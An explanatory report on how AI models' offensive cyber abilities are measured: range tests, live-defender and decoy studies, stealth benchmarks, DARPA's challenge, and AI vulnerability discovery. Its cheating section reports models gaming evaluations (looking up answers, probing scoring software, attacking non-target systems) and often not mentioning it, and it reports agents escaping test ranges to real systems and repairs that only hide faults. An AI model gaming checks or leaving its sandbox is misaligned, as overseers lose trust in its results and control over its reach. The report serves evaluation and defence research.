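| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
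|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. Excluding that run is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would still give 11 successes in 12.

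Twelve successes in twelve runs are much more informative than three in ten. If the true success rate were r, the probability of twelve successes in a row would be r¹², which falls to 5% when r is about 0.78. The result therefore puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate above about 78% with 95% confidence. Wilson's method, which also allows for error in the other direction, gives a lower limit of 76%. To show a rate above 95% with the same confidence, AISI would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $10,000 at the median price.

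These figures apply only to repeated attempts on Zero Energy. If one weakness made the network unusually easy for this model, all twelve runs could have benefited from it. Singer and colleagues' 40 networks are much easier, but they are better for judging whether an agent can cope with different layouts. The strongest evidence would come from several networks built to Zero Energy's standard, with a few runs on each.

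AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed the task with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even ten failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. The two newer models still did much better, succeeding in every run that finished.

#### How the models got in

According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the successful models ran experiments, built their own tools, and combined what they had learned on different systems. Their work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and communication protocols.

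AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, but models also had less reason to do it there. Those ranges contained a planted route, so a model that could exploit a familiar weakness didn't need to do original research. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network as the newer models, is better evidence that they had a new ability.

Models that succeed every time still differ in speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time and cost about 40% as much, though both figures also depend on how OpenAI runs its models and what it charges for them. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, people spent those months building the range, so the comparison doesn't show how long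 human attackers would have taken.

#### The conditions of the test

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI told the Guardian that it released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work. The results remain relevant to anyone who gets around those safeguards and to approved security professionals whose version refuses fewer requests.

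The mistake in the range's router also gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended. AISI considers the runs effectively equivalent to an "assumed compromise" test, in which security testers start with a foothold inside the network, as they often do. The models still had no passwords, and what they achieved from there was difficult, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

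No security team was monitoring the range, so the models did not have to avoid detection. The range also lacked patches released since September, so it was at least ten weeks out of date when the tests began. That delay is long but not extraordinary, given that the median flaw in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch fully.

Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud services. The models had less to search, but they also had fewer forgotten accounts and careless employees to exploit. It's hard to say whether a real company of the same size would be easier or harder to attack, even if it had no team of defenders.

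"Hardened" can also mean different things in different tests. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets", although the same model took over Zero Energy in every completed run. Irregular mainly tested whether the model could find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. On a company network, an intruder can combine smaller weaknesses in several systems, so it may not have to defeat the best-protected product.

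AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber capability. On the day AISI published them, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which states that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The test doesn't establish how much the risk has risen for a company with good monitoring. It gives stronger grounds for concern to a company that relies on a sound network design and automated protection but has nobody to respond to an alert, because the models took over Zero Energy despite both defences.

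AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The models might be more capable with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human expert directing them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help such an expert.

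## What range tests leave out or distort

The Zero Energy result may be a lower bound on the models' abilities, but it may also exaggerate the danger to a company with a good security team. Most range tests have errors in both directions. Missing defenders, planted weaknesses and leaked answers make an attacker look more capable than it would be against a real company, while small token budgets, basic tools and too few attempts make it look less capable. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but not precisely enough to combine them into a single correction.

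### Networks where nobody responds

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy later added automated protection but, as Thesis9 points out, still had no security team watching. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) also used a network with no active defender, and it says its findings don't show how agents would cope with one.

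Even a small chance of being caught at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, but at each step defenders have a probability d of noticing it and removing it permanently. It finishes with probability (1 − d)³², which is about 52% for d = 0.02 and 19% for d = 0.05. On a range without defenders, the same agent would score 100%. The formula is only a rough guide, because some steps are much easier to detect than others and an agent might act more stealthily on a defended network.

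### Adding a live defender

Few published studies so far set a live defender against an LLM attacker on an emulated company network. The most detailed is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked and either the same model or the smaller alias2-mini defended. The table shows how many flags (hidden strings that prove a break-in) the attacker captured in one-hour sessions.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
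|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

When only one machine was defended, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, usually because it could use another machine with the same flaw. The study's headline figure for attackers' success against defenders, 0–55%, leaves out these cases. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely. On the larger network, a single agent with administrator access did this for as little as $1.31.

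These defenders won mainly by locking the network down early rather than by detecting an intruder. On the smaller network, the single agent secured every machine within three minutes, whereas the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when nobody was defending. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, and the researchers did not penalise this. The Swedish range study counted taking a machine offline as a loss, so under its scoring the same defence could have caused a greater loss than the attack.

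The researchers, who mainly work for the security company Alias Robotics and the range supplier CYBER RANGES, also used two larger professional exercises. In both, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and its administrator passwords. In the one based on a company network, the attacker took 11 machines in about four hours when there was no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took six in about twelve hours, but still gained control of the network's accounts. The defender had changed the account passwords but left default ones on the monitoring system, whose records revealed the new passwords. In an earlier session without a defender, the attacker had also taken only six machines, after some workstations crashed, so the extra time is better evidence of the defender's effect than the lower count.

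The other exercise simulated two organisations. The attacker took 16 machines when there was no defender and none against either defending model, but this comparison is misleading because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended sessions lasted less than seven hours each. In one undefended session of about four hours, it took only three machines. The smaller defending model also put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure in that session mainly to existing protections, such as strong passwords.

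*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested whether LLM defenders could contain an ongoing attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware. The defenders succeeded in 13 of 18 trials on a small network (95% interval 49–88%). In four of the five failures, the control software rejected the model's report because it didn't fit the required format. In the fifth, the model decided not to act.

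### Decoys

In *Perry* (2025), a study of deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 with them. If decoys had no effect, both successes would fall among the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time. When decoys were present, the attacker spent about 90% of its commands on them, which is stronger evidence that they had an effect.

Decoys are less useful when the attacker has an easier option. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set small LLMs against an imitation web service. In a preliminary test, the attacker ignored the decoys and used a real access key that the service had leaked. In a larger experiment with a different model, the attacker stole the records in all 20 runs with the leak open and in none of the 20 with it closed. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a false one that triggered an alarm. In 20 runs with the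 false key, the attacker stole nothing, and the alarm cut it off in 19.

Closing the leak had already prevented every theft, so the experiment couldn't show whether the false key alone would have prevented any. It did show that the key was a good way to identify the attacker. But in a separate test, a legitimate AI agent used the false key instead of the one it had been given, so companies that rely on AI agents may get false alarms from such traps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) also tests decoys on web applications, so it is unclear how well they would work across a whole company network.

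### Measuring stealth

Irregular tests evasion separately from other skills. It gives a model a task to complete while avoiding detection by monitoring systems. The model has a limited number of interactions and succeeds if it recovers a hidden string.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did improve in the other two categories, reaching 100% on network attacks and rising from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. According to Irregular, Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges across the three categories at least once. Both unsolved challenges must have been in evasion, since Astra averaged 100% in the other two categories.

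A range that doesn't track alerts would show the improvement in attacking but not the lack of improvement in stealth. But the 52% is an average over a particular set of challenges, not the chance that an intrusion at a company would go unnoticed. Each company has its own mix of tools and analysts, and an intruder may have to avoid them for days.

### Planted routes and published answers

A range with a planted route always has a way to the target, whereas a real company's network may have no usable route, or may have one that no range designer would think to include. AISI has partly addressed this problem with Zero Energy.

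Published solutions can also inflate a score. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of agents appeared to capture 19 of the 27 flags on Dante, a commercial training network. The agents had looked up solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. A single agent had also captured 14, so without this check the researchers might have concluded that teams were better attackers than single agents.

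### Cheating

AISI counts looking up solutions as cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Models also attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software for answers. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported unprompted cheating attempts by every model tested, in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

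The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI obtained these figures by having another LLM review each run. That LLM may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on cheating.

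AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published scores. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. The table counts attempts to cheat, not successes, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been without this review. Asking the models about their cheating can't replace the review, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Checking also slows evaluations down and can't always make their results reliable. For example, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

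Cheating makes a score a less accurate measure of the intended skill. But an agent that cheats by breaking into the scoring software still demonstrates hacking ability, and real intruders don't follow an evaluator's rules. Evaluators should therefore exclude such runs from the score but report them separately, as AISI has done.

### Token budgets

Many successes come late in a run, so tests that cap tokens can miss them. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never reached $60, so a real attacker would have little reason to stop earlier.

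AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, T:

success rate ≈ a + b log₂ T

Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about b percentage points. An increase from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is about 4.3 doublings. Suppose an older model scores 30% at the lower cap and gains 2 points per doubling, while a newer one scores 40% and gains 5. At the higher cap they score about 39% and 62%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 23. An evaluator who kept the lower cap would miss more than half of the newer model's improvement over the older one.

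Larger token budgets also lengthen a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

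Using the lower budget, AISI had previously estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This comparison is only illustrative, because AISI's two estimates cover different periods, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the evaluator's choice of budget.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even larger caps may be too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on AISI's puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million.

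A low token cap is still useful in some tests. AISI explained that without one, models succeeded so often on its narrow tasks that it couldn't calculate time horizons, because the calculation requires some failures. Only six of the tasks took a human eight hours or more, so estimates of long horizons are uncertain. A low cap can also be enough for some comparisons. When AISI matched open-weight models, which anyone can download, to closed models of similar ability, it found the same matches at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million.

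### Tools and repeated attempts

AISI also acknowledges that its simple scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, lowers success rates. The effect varies with the model and the task, but the Incalmo experiments showed that it can be very large. Technical failures can also lower scores. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of Claude Opus 4.5's ten single-agent runs on Dante captured at most one flag because connections dropped or tools froze, while its best run captured eight flags.

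Running only a few attempts can hide things that a model does occasionally, even though it doesn't bias the average success rate. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs against the same target, 100 for each of four models, in which strategies and results varied widely. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reused a password from one service on another in 49% of its runs. Behaviour that common would probably show up in five runs. But if a model does something in only 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of the five. Rare behaviour matters because a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies needs only an occasional success.

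### Ranges that are not isolated

In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside their test environments, including in 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*. Evaluators can't assume that a range is isolated just because its target is simulated. They have to restrict what the range can connect to and monitor the agents during runs. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model staying within its limits.

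Tighter isolation makes testing safer but less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet to find information and download tools. An agent may do worse on a newly restricted range because it has lost access to something it used before, so its scores from before and after the restriction may not be comparable.

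## Tests on real software and live networks

Testing a model on real software avoids one weakness of a range, because nobody planted the flaws or arranged the systems to make an attack possible. But researchers don't know in advance how many flaws the software contains, and a model may report some that don't exist.

### How a model finds and repairs a flaw

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Copies of the model then work on different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy looks for possible vulnerabilities in the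 code and runs the program to test them. It then either reports that it found none or describes a vulnerability and includes an attack that demonstrates it.

The demonstration shows that a reported flaw is real. For errors in handling memory, researchers can run the program with a sanitizer, an added check that stops it when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real. Other mistakes, such as a login check that somebody can skip, may not cause a crash, so confirming them takes more judgement. Another copy of the model then reads each report and filters out real but trivial flaws.

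Models can find flaws that older automated methods miss. The main one of these methods is fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers had missed in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg used a certain number to mark an empty entry in a table, but an extremely unusual video could make the same number appear as a real value. Random changes to ordinary videos are unlikely to produce such a file, but someone reading the code can see that the two meanings conflict. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

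Searching for flaws is cheap by the standards of security work. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

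To repair a flaw, a model works out the cause, edits the code and checks the result. The program must still build, the input that triggered the flaw must no longer do so, and the project's own tests must pass. If a check fails, the model tries again.

Until users install the repair, a newly found flaw is useful to attackers as well as to the developer who has to fix it. An attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, and until recently models were bad at this. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws from Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment, though Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the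 model better at repairing flaws.

Publishing a patch doesn't end the danger either, because the patch itself guides attackers to the flaw, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They use "N-day" for a publicly disclosed flaw that some devices still have, and "patch gap" for the delay before those devices are updated. If the maker of the accountancy practice's edge device releases a patch and the practice installs it six weeks later, attackers with a capable model have most of those six weeks to work backwards from the patch to an exploit.

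### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of AI systems on the full process from discovering vulnerabilities to repairing them is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It grew out of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which autonomous programs attacked and defended software written for the contest. AIxCC also banned human help, but it used real open-source software and gave the teams access to LLMs.

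*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code, logs and results of the final, held in August 2025. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. The organisers added flaws to real projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that a model couldn't reproduce a known answer from its training data. In two-thirds of the scored challenges, the organisers also specified which recent code change the systems had to examine, which made the search much narrower.

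Teams earned up to two points for proving a flaw and up to six for repairing one. Last-minute submissions earned only half as many. The organisers tested every repair against every team's proofs, so a repair that blocked only the input its own team had used to trigger the flaw could fail.

DARPA (2024) gives the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives those of the final:

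| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Repairs for real flaws | – | 11 |

These totals combine all the teams, so perhaps no single system did this well. 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them repaired. DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for work on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found another 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

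#### What $152 paid for

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a "task" as any successful submission, which could be a proof, a repair, a correct judgement of a security alert, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so at $152 each there must have been about 2,400 successful submissions, far more than the number of distinct flaws.

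Dividing the same total by the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. That overstates the cost for one system, because seven teams paid to search the same code. It is still a better figure to compare with a bug bounty, which normally pays for a flaw only once.

#### How much the language models contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without any LLM, on the final's challenges and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where the input often had to follow complicated rules. The competitors found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to the LLMs. For 15 of these, the system had been given the change to examine. The final is therefore good evidence that LLMs can work out how to trigger a flaw in a known area, but weaker evidence that they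 can find one anywhere in a large program.

The rankings depended heavily on engineering. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The systems of both runners-up stopped working partway through the week. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

#### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

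The contest's most useful finding for defenders is that repairs can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Two reviewers then read every repair that passed the automatic checks, and judged 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong.

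Some of these repairs hid the symptom. Agents often limited the number of repetitions in an endless loop instead of correcting the fault that kept it running. Other repairs changed what the program did. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, and the project's tests didn't check those colours.

The competitors' repairs varied widely in accuracy. Team Atlanta's were correct 83.8% of the time and Theori's only 31.7%. Theori still came third because the scoring penalised inaccuracy lightly. A team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points on a challenge. In a real project, someone has to review each bad repair, and if the reviewer misses the mistake, users install it.

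### Counting flaws in the world's software

Google's Big Sleep, built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, was one of the first programmes to use an LLM agent to search for flaws in real software. An AIxCC team had found a bug in the database program SQLite at the 2024 semifinal, which led Google to test its agent on the same program. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) reported that the agent found a different, exploitable flaw in SQLite, which the developers fixed the same day, before it reached an official release.

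In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 reported flaws, mostly in open-source software. The agent had found and reproduced each one itself, and a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. Google withheld the details because developers hadn't yet repaired the flaws.

In a far larger programme, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so they could search their own software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Outsiders can't check the ten thousand total because most of the flaws were in partners' private code.

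The evidence for open-source software is easier to assess. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for all its Claude models, and on 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
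| Repaired | 629 |

The outside firms reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers. They judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be valid, but that includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the code.

The 94% may be too high for the full set of 37,966 candidates, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of them and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. Anthropic also sent most of its reports (3,225 of 5,087) to maintainers without this outside review, so those flaws are not independently confirmed. In some cases, the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

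The models are less reliable at rating a flaw's severity than at recognising one. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 91% were real, but only 62% were that severe. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the second is much larger and is a good reason to have people check the ratings.

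#### Why so few are repaired

By May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. By November, they had repaired 12% of the flaws of all severities. These figures cover different sets of flaws, and many of the reports were recent. By convention, finders give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that were made without an announcement. Even so, the gap between the numbers of flaws found and repaired is too large for delays in counting to explain fully.

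Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. Customers of an Anthropic security tool used an older model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that the delay comes less from writing a patch than from getting a maintainer to check and accept it. Even after a flaw is counted as patched, users may not have installed the patch yet.

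On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the levels of capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

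- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" for its next model, Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. It released the model two days later.

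#### ExploitBench and the problem of memory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its choice.

The benchmark combines the results of five attempts at each flaw, so a perfect score doesn't require perfect reliability. If a model succeeded in 70% of its attempts on every flaw, its chance of full marks would be

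(1 − 0.3⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 90%

OpenAI was more concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different V8 flaw from 2024 that it knew from its training data. Exploiting that flaw takes skill, but the result also shows that material memorised in training can raise the model's score.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Memory probably explains some of Astra's fall from 100%, but perhaps not all, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running code, which may not combine five attempts in the same way. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of progress, since both models faced the same flaws.

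The new set still tests whether a model can exploit a flaw that somebody else found. During the test, however, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. Nobody had published these flaws, so Astra can't have memorised them.

#### A browser and an operating system

OpenAI's most direct evidence comes from longer tests on a browser and an operating system, neither of which it has named. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, access to the web and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

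After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that took over the browser. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the final version of the attack, opening a web page file was enough to run commands on the computer. This required escaping the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attack that gets into one part of the browser. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

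These tests come close to the first "Critical" condition, but that condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes success on two. It is also unclear how many other targets the experts tried, if any. To show "many", OpenAI has to rely partly on broader tests with easier targets. In one of those tests, Astra broke into 10 of 22 programs like those OpenAI uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

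### What Irregular means by "hardened"

Irregular tested Astra on a much wider range of products. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of real phones, databases, browsers and other systems, each with a fixed goal such as reading a protected file. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. To prove it has succeeded, the model must recover a hidden value that it could reach only by breaking in.

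Because nobody knows the solutions, Irregular uses factors such as the system's complexity and how closely experts have examined it to predict how hard each challenge will be. It compares models only on the same version of the benchmark, run at the same time, because a flaw becomes easier to exploit once its details are public.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
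| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Astra more than doubled the number of challenges solved. The predicted difficulty levels don't match the models' results very well, since Astra did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three of the lower levels. The results therefore don't establish "Elite" as a clear limit. Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is also weak evidence, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

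Irregular and OpenAI seem to have used the word "hardened" differently, so the limit that Irregular reported for Astra, "fully hardened targets", may not contradict OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's assessment doesn't define "fully hardened".

Their browser tests illustrate the problem. In Irregular's test, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox and noted that a real attack would need a second exploit to escape it. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox of an official browser release with its normal protections on, which by Irregular's reasoning is a much more complete attack.

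The test conditions also differed. Irregular gave models no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and many copies of itself for more than a day. A model could fail under Irregular's conditions and succeed under OpenAI's, so both companies could be right.

Both findings can be true if Astra can break some very well-protected products given enough time and computing power, but can't yet do so routinely. That supports a cautious rating, because a single exploit for a popular browser could affect millions of people. It is less clear whether that ability satisfies the word "many". But OpenAI needed to meet only one of its two conditions, and the later result on Zero Energy is relevant to the second. The companies could settle much of the disagreement by publishing which protections were on in each test.

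### AI agents and professional testers on a university network

In the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), ten professional testers, six existing AI agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS attempted the same task on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. Unlike the software tests above, this task required them to navigate an organisation's network. In ARTEMIS, one LLM directs several others, which investigate different machines at the same time, and a separate step checks their findings before submitting them.

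The researchers scored each valid flaw for the technical skill it required and the harm an attacker could do with it. ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct, which implies that about two of eleven were false. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, even though some used the same underlying models as ARTEMIS, so the software around the model made a large difference.

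ARTEMIS had a higher rate of false reports than the professionals. It sometimes tried a common password, received a normal-looking web page and treated this as a successful login, when the page was only the login screen again. It also struggled with programs that needed a mouse and a graphical display, and missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals found through a graphical interface. But it used the command line to break into an old server that several people had abandoned because their browsers would not load its outdated page.

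One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional. The comparison leaves out the time needed to check its reports, but ARTEMIS made so few that checking them would not have taken long.

The trial used a real university network, but the university's staff knew about it and allowed activity that they would usually have blocked. The ranking therefore shows how well people and agents find weaknesses with permission, but provides little evidence of whether either could have done so unnoticed. Ten professionals on one network are also too few to establish how agents compare with the profession as a whole.

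The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Companies have since used newer models on their own systems, though not in a comparable contest against people. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers. If other companies see the same improvement, newer models may no longer have the problem with false reports that most clearly separated ARTEMIS from the professionals in 2025.

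## Attacks in which AI use has been observed

Evaluators can read every command an agent issues during a test, but investigators of a real attack may have only the traces on the victim's machines. A command from a language model looks the same there as one a person typed, so investigators have to infer from other evidence whether AI took part and how much it did.

### How investigators recognise AI in an attack

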